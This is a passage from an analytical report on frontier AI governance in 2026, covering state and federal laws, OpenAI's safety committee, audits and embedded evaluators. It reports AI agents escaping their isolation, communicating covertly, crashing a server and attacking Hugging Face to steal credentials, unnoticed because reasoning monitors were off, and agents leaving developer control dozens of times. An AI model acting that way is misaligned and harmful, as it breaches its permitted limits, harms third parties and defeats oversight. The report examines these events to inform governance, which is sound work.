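The governance clause would permit either arrangement, and probably also xAI's 2025 framework, in which the Future of Life Institute found no oversight body. xAI's June 2026 version borrows terms from the EU Code, which suggests that the Code may be influencing what companies write about governance more than SB 53 is. This is plausible because the Code contains wording that company lawyers can copy.

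A developer can easily change such a text, as Anthropic has done with its policy. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the range of insiders its security measures had to stop. In February 2026, it dropped a commitment to hold back more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. That may be right, but self-written rules have a general weakness, because a company can revise a commitment when it becomes burdensome.

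Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text within 30 days and justify the change. It doesn't need permission, and the justification doesn't have to be convincing. Critics can still compare the two versions, which they could not always do when companies could change their policies without announcing it.

The 30-day rule may not apply to a developer's most ambitious promises. If only Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework counts as its framework under SB 53, California cannot penalise the company for departing from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban on misleading statements would still cover the company's public statements about both documents.

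Reorganisation causes few legal difficulties under these laws. A developer that merges its research and product divisions and abolishes the job of risk officer has to rewrite the relevant paragraph, publish it and give a reason. A bank covered by Regulation YY could not abolish the post, and an offshore operator might have to wait three months. The states' approach handles change better than either, mainly because the company decides whether the new arrangement is as good as the old one.

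### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as hiding what it was doing, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

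OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that OpenAI had meant to require these extra safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to act autonomously for long periods. Based on indirect tests, it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The Midas Project did not accept this reading.

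OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied, though its reading may be what its staff intended. When a regulator writes an ambiguous rule, the regulator or a court can settle its meaning. Here a court would have to work out what a company meant by its own policy, and the company could argue that its reading was reasonable and in good faith. A developer is therefore legally safer if it writes vaguely, even though a transparency law should encourage clear writing.

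As of early December 2026, California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case over the allegation or any other case under SB 53. The law has been in effect for less than a year, and British regulators took five years to fine TSB's chief information officer, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about how seriously the state will enforce it.

### New York's office and the Illinois auditors

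New York has something closer to a supervisor. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services that will enforce the RAISE Act, write regulations and publish an annual report on AI safety. Fees on developers will fund the office, which partly addresses the funding problem that offshore inspectors had, but it must still compete with AI companies for experts.

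The department already supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules require most of them to have a chief information security officer who reports to the board. The office could in principle use its rule-making power to ask AI developers for more detail on who is responsible for what. It is less clear whether it could require a risk officer, because the legislature removed a similar requirement.

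Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to independent verification.

Under the engrossed bill, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", so the audit covers more than whether the company followed its plan. SB 1047 used nearly the same phrase in its audit requirements.

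The governance clause doesn't require a developer to designate a responsible officer, but an auditor who has to assess the designation of senior personnel would have to report it if there were none. Many developers will probably appoint one to avoid that finding. Whether an officer is empowered is a question about effectiveness, so a good auditor would look at what happened after the officer objected to something.

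The Illinois bill requires developers to obtain an auditor's opinion on whether their governance works, but it does not strictly require the governance to work. A developer can be fined for having no audit or for not following its framework, but the bill sets no penalty for having a powerless risk officer. If the framework never promised the officer any power, the company can keep the arrangement even if an auditor criticises it.

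The bill's rules on independence are reasonable but incomplete. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Facebook did, and no official has to approve the choice. The developer must give the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but it can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on site. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Even the attorney general may receive a redacted copy, whereas the FTC can demand the working documents of Meta's assessor.

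The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so there will be no evidence about these audits for some time. Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that the three similar laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere. If so, the Illinois audit could affect governance well beyond Illinois.

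### The federal bills of 2026

Congress's main effort of the year began in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that looked much like the state laws, called the Great American AI Act. It would have required public safety frameworks and blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the block was aimed at state laws that specifically regulate model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that blocking state laws so broadly would make it do more harm than good.

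On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set duties that vary with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The audit requirement would put something like the Illinois audit into federal law.

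By December the proposals had become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who examines the developer and how much the government decides:

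- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

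The bills that Hashim and colleagues describe focus on the model and who gets to test it, and the features they cover do not include a required committee or chief risk officer. The bills would change governance mostly by making release depend on someone the company doesn't control. Under the MONITOR Act, even a developer with a weak risk officer could not release a model that failed its review, whereas under SB 53 nobody outside the company can stop a release.

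One provision of the SAFE AI Act would regulate how developers run themselves. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. For oversight, CAISI could prescribe that a named person approve each training run, or it could ask the company to show that its researchers understand what the automated systems are doing and can stop them. The second rule would be closer to an outcome-based requirement, and government evaluators inside the company would be well placed to check compliance.

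The choice between private and government examiners is partly about independence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues in a release published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI and that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, would do better. Competition could improve the verifiers' methods, but if developers choose and pay them, it could also reward the most lenient. Facebook's first privacy assessments are a warning of that risk. Because catastrophic outcomes are rare, a lenient verifier could stay in business for years before one exposed it.

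The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another proposed framework, suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private assessment industry. It also warns that CAISI's staffing and tools would limit the quality of any review before release. If a backlog formed, officials would have to delay every model or approve some without examining them properly. Cullen found a similar shortage of inspectors in the North Sea.

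Developers are lobbying on the same questions. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

None of the three bills is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Some companies already host outside evaluators by agreement, but the others could have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

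## The safety committee conditions placed on OpenAI in 2025

None of the three state AI laws requires a safety committee, but OpenAI must have one. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring on condition that a committee of its nonprofit parent could stop the release of a model. They relied on charity law, which applied because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Like the FTC's orders against Facebook, these conditions prescribe a structure for one company.

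### The 2023 board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In a letter defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. From 2019 a for-profit subsidiary raised money and sold products, but the nonprofit's board controlled it and could dismiss its chief executive.

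In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned five days later (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

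The directors had full legal authority to make their decision, but it failed because they could not run the company without its staff, who could get jobs elsewhere. A law that gives a committee the right to decide can't make employees or investors accept the decision.

The crisis is only a partial guide to safety decisions. The board's stated reason for dismissing Altman was concern about his honesty, not a dangerous model, and it explained little to the staff. A one-month delay to one model is much easier for employees to accept than the removal of a popular chief executive, so a power to stop releases might hold up better than the power to dismiss Altman did.

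### How the attorneys general gained influence

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had started a review that October, when news of the plan emerged. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. After both offices pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. That September, the two attorneys general told the board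 that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement, according to MLex.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted to restructure without a court fight. This method would not work on a developer that has never been a charity, and it works best when the company needs something from the state.

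### What the terms require

OpenAI signed a memorandum with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two sets of terms are nearly the same. The main ones, from the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice, are these:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. It oversees safety and security in the development and release of models, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.
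- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever information the company's directors receive about safety.
- Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director had to be off the company's board.
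- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. A majority must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member until that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was already its chair before the 2025 conditions and stayed on under them. OpenAI could previously have weakened the committee whenever it liked, but it has now promised two states to keep it. It must also give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

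This committee can block a release, unlike Facebook's privacy committee or the optional risk officer in the EU's Code of Practice. Besides checking whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework, it can decide that the framework's thresholds are too weak.

The duty to consider only the mission is closer to an outcome-based requirement, because it concerns how directors decide. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, it requires them to leave lost revenue out of *M*, the payoff from heeding an objection. It is also very hard to verify, since a director who approves a release can give a safety reason whatever the real motive was. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, therefore urged the attorneys general in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) to require the committee to record its reasoning in writing when it makes each important decision.

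The memorandum does not include that requirement. It gives California these sources of information:

- Senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes, such as a change of control or a new mission for the company. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review these changes.

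No term requires OpenAI to tell the state when the committee stops a release, or when it considers doing so and decides not to. The right to hire experts covers the major corporate changes but not safety decisions.

### Directors with two jobs

In September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots using OpenAI's models. The two directors who joined in July lead banks that are OpenAI customers.

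The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company. After the restructuring it held about 26 per cent of the company, worth some $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The nonprofit would presumably spend the money on good causes, but delaying a release could still cost it a great deal.

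Shareholders other than the nonprofit have limited power over the company's directors. They can remove a director with a two-thirds vote, but can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow shares, they would need about 90 per cent of the shares that the nonprofit doesn't own (0.667 ÷ 0.74). They cannot remove anyone from the nonprofit's board, so the committee's members are fairly safe from removal by investors.

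The terms do much less about pressure from staff, which the board also faced in 2023. If the committee blocked a model that most employees wanted to release, those employees could threaten to leave again. The attorneys general could go to court to defend the committee's authority, a step the 2023 board never took, but a court can't order people to keep working at OpenAI.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board arguably tried to do so in 2023 and failed, which partly supports him. Evidence from 2026 suggests the committee has had more success with narrower decisions.

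### Reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its safety teams and their leaders repeatedly since 2024:

- It dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October.
- It later dissolved the Mission Alignment team and, shortly before the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, the Preparedness team, according to campaigners in *OpenAI Report Card*.
- It had hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic only that February, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported.
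- Its head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face.
- It fired three safety researchers that autumn.

The work may have continued despite these changes. Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that other teams had taken over some of the dissolved teams' research, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). The changes still make OpenAI a good test of how well prescribed structures work when a company changes. The table shows how the terms would fare and adds a hypothetical one for comparison.

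| Term | What it depends on | Effect of a reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Power to halt a release | A committee of the nonprofit's board | None |
| Duty to consider only the mission on safety | The company's certificate of incorporation | None, and it covers any successor to the committee |
| Independence of the chair | The role, whoever holds it | None |
| Meetings with California twice a year | The Mission & Strategy Committee | Needs rewriting if the nonprofit abolishes that committee |
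| Yearly training for directors on both boards | The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers | Needs rewriting if the company abolishes the post |
| Imaginary: the Preparedness team must approve each release | A named team | Fails when the company dissolves the team |

The attorneys general gave the most important powers to the safety committee, which sits at the level of the company that changes least. According to the campaigners' account, they would have had to renegotiate within a year if they had given the power over releases to the Preparedness team. A stock market listing could be a harder test of the arrangement, because the nonprofit controls the company only as long as it holds a special class of shares. OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August 2026 that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the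 committee's rights would survive a listing.

A committee of part-time directors relies on the company's staff for information, so it can keep all its powers and still become less effective if the company closes a team that used to brief it. The memorandum allows for this by requiring the company to supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

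### Delayed releases

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk argued that they had abandoned the charitable mission, and the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information before its final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said that nobody had pushed back.

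Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work at a trial where OpenAI benefited from showing that the nonprofit had real influence. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed them as a result. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that it accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

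In September 2026 OpenAI announced a more public delay, holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

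Beaumont's report does not mention the committee, which might have ordered the delay, approved it or only heard about it. The delay is a good sign for governance at OpenAI, because a warning from researchers seems to have changed a launch, but it is weaker evidence about the committee. Similarly, when critics questioned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, OpenAI cited its full governance process and the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, according to Fortune (2026).

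Outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security" and need the committee's approval. The memorandum defines the committee's authority partly by a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and partly by "current practice" before the restructuring, but OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor a description of the practice. OpenAI had to give California the contract containing the approval right, but the public has not seen that either.

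### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so the power to halt a release was of little use. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

1. From 12 May 2026, AI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an improvised message board.
2. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
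3. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.
4. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code.
5. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. The systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

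The committee's authority covers model development, so it could probably have stopped the tests if it had known about the problem in June. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee. The memorandum doesn't specify which incidents staff must report to the committee or how quickly, whereas the OCC's guidelines for large banks set out when risk managers should take a problem to the board. A rule like that would have helped only if staff had recognised how serious the activity was, which they apparently did not.

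OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. In September the nonprofit also added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to its board and the committee. His appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, about six weeks before the deadline. In *OpenAI Report Card*, campaigners called this the bare minimum, because only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board at the time.

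OpenAI would probably not have chosen Christiano if it wanted a quiet director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify little of the committee's own work while OpenAI keeps it private.

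Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI fired, addressed their complaint to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and say they worked with outside safety groups within the norms of the time. They argue that OpenAI's handling of the firings has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their account, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss them. But if they are right about their colleagues, that fear could harm the committee more than the loss of a team, because part-time directors depend on employees who are willing to report bad news.

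OpenAI has responded to its critics partly by promising more outside scrutiny. It wrote to California's governor to support adding independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53, and in November it announced that four organisations would place assessors inside the company. Jain has said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for safety.

### California's lawsuit

In May 2026, before the incident, a coalition of campaigners asked Bonta to revisit the 2025 agreement. After the incident he opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A group of 15 states also demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding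 Transparency From OpenAI*.

In mid-November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public, knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

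The state brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint's opening paragraphs mention neither the committee nor the 2025 memorandum. One likely reason is that it is easier to prove what OpenAI's agents did to other companies' computers than what its directors considered when making a safety decision. A claim that the directors had considered profit would require evidence from within the board.

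The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. If they are accurate, the attorney general did not get the information he needed from either his subpoenas or a year of access to OpenAI's senior managers under the memorandum.

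## How outsiders check governance inside AI companies

Most outsiders lack an attorney general's subpoena power. They can read what a company publishes, rely on auditors who work for it, or try to get their own people inside the company.

### Scoring the published frameworks

In December 2025 six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs itself. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 50 per cent if it covered the practice moderately well, and 100 per cent if nothing was missing. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria,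 two others checked all the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for each of the 780 scores.

The median score for governance was 20 per cent. Anthropic had the highest, at 49 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, at 7 per cent. The results were uneven across practices:

| Practice | Typical result | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk committee of managers | Median of 0% | G42, an Abu Dhabi company, 90% |
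| Executive risk officer | Eight of twelve at 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Internal audit | Seven of twelve at 0% | Microsoft, 50% |
| Central risk function | Median of 0% | NVIDIA, 50% |
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | Ten of twelve at 50% or more | Six companies, 75% |

Most companies described how they would decide whether to release a model, but few described anyone whose job was to check that decision. OpenAI was a partial exception, scoring 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group.

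A company that copied the best answer to every governance question would have scored 75 per cent. The gap between that score and the median was larger for governance than for any other group of criteria. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still immature. This fits the idea that governance is ready for specific rules before model testing is, though it shows only that companies can make such promises in writing.

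SaferAI defends its criteria on the grounds that aviation, nuclear power and banking have used similar practices for decades, and that the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies. Its researchers think independent officers and auditors help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. They describe the criteria as an aspiration, so a low score doesn't mean a company is worse than its peers. They answer the objection that a company may do more than it publishes by saying that companies ought to document these practices publicly.

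These scores have acknowledged limits. A company may not do what its framework promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The scores also don't measure quality, so a company can earn credit for using an incompetent outside auditor.

SaferAI's criteria also partly reward familiar structures. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer even though the researchers could not tell whether the officer makes the risky decisions or challenges them, which is the main thing to know for the release duty. A developer with no such officer, but with a council of researchers that can stop a release, would lose those marks and might recover only some of them under another heading. SaferAI reduces this problem by accepting alternatives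 for some criteria. Still, the governance score seems to come closest to measuring how much a company's documents resemble those of a well-organised bank, and there is little evidence that requiring banks to adopt that structure made them safer.

The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which then came third overall. This involvement did not necessarily bias the scoring, but a framework written with help from the people who designed the test will probably do well on it.

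The scores did not obviously predict which companies would have incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest totals, and the following summer models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. This is only weak evidence against the scores, because the two companies build some of the most capable models and other developers may have failed to notice or disclose similar incidents.

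Much of SaferAI's assessment is now out of date because Anthropic and xAI have replaced the texts it scored. *OpenAI Report Card*, a newer scorecard from campaigners, covers only OpenAI. It grades the company against its agreement with the attorneys general a year on, and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The graders are open critics of OpenAI, so their marks need more caution than SaferAI's. But they compared a specific promise with what the company did afterwards, which nobody can do by reading a framework alone.

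### How internal audit would work

Jonas Schuett argued in 2024 that frontier developers need internal auditors because a board usually learns about risk from the managers who create it. Auditors who report to the board could tell it which risk practices don't work and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what this would involve. They divide the auditors' work into five stages. The examples here are illustrative and follow the release duty:

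1. The auditors learn how the company works, including who trains models, who approves releases and what the company has promised regulators.
2. They identify and rank the risks. One might be that managers approve releases before the safety team has finished testing.
3. They list everything they could examine, from the controls on who can copy a model to the board's own oversight.
4. The chief audit executive, who leads the team, proposes a plan for the coming months that gives priority to the largest risks. The board approves it.
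5. The auditors carry out each audit and report the results. For the release duty they would pull the files on several releases, check what the risk officer had received and when, and interview the people involved.

An audit can cover the model (whether its safety tests are sound), the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or governance (such as who can override an objection). Gomez and colleagues think audits of the model give the most direct information about dangerous capabilities, but these audits are expensive, slow down releases and quickly become outdated as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and cause little disruption.

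Gomez and colleagues also expect governance audits to stay valid longer than other audits, because structures and lines of authority change infrequently. That seems optimistic for AI companies. OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in a little over two years, and an audit of how one of them challenged releases could have been useless a few months later. The board's safety committee survived, so the assumption may hold better at the top of a company than at lower levels. Gomez and colleagues do recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies, and the options they consider include quarterly audits, quick reviews after an event and continuous auditing.

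They favour a mixed team, in which the chief audit executive is an employee and brings in outside specialists. Few people can judge both a dangerous-capability test and a committee's decision-making, so a company would struggle to hire a complete team. A mixed team also makes it easier to protect confidential information. For instance, a company could let its own auditor read board papers and model code, but give a specialist access to only one set of logs, for a limited time, on a secure computer in the office. Such a team could fill the assurance role in the EU's Code of Practice.

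#### Capture by management

Schuett warned that senior managers can capture internal auditors. Managers who influence the audit team's budget and pay can encourage it to study expense claims instead of model releases, and an auditor who hopes for a better job elsewhere in the company has a reason to go along. Auditors may also be paid partly in company shares, which could lose value if a release is delayed. According to Gomez and colleagues, Schuett also expected independence to be hard to maintain in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

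To protect internal auditors' independence, the board usually appoints the chief audit executive, sets that person's pay and meets them without managers present. The profession's standards also call for an outside assessment of each audit team at least every five years. An AI developer could meet that standard without having had an assessment since before ChatGPT's release. These measures do not help if the directors do not want to know about problems. Silicon Valley Bank had internal auditors, but its examiners judged them ineffective.

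If a law simply required internal audit, the cheapest way to comply would be to hire a few generalists and never involve them in a release.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes the main argument for putting outsiders inside the company. Evaluators have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that outsiders can't learn about by testing the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

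In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job would include verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, which is closer to checking governance than ordinary model testing is. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started, and compared the team to the bank examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks.

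*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes generous terms for METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

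This is a change from a year earlier, when all twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference.

#### What METR found and could not show

METR's first large assessment with high access examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on it for eleven weeks from August with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

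In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. METR had read Anthropic's private data, whereas the Midas Project had to rely on public documents when it argued about OpenAI's threshold in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

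Readers can't check that argument in the same way. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its estimate. For the accompanying review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR could disclose only whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

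A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White refused to share the full report with the committee and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but the public has to trust METR unless a supervisor with legal powers can read the evidence and keep it confidential.

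Before the October terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a company's employees might have to decline to audit that company.

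The point about authority is the strongest, because no law yet requires Anthropic to host METR. Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, with some damage to its reputation, whereas a bank can't end its examinations. However, bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, and those at Silicon Valley Bank were slow to use their legal powers. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but it can say publicly that the company may have missed its own warning sign.

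### OpenAI's narrower pilots

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors' terms vary, and two have published theirs in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, according to Amodei's promise | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
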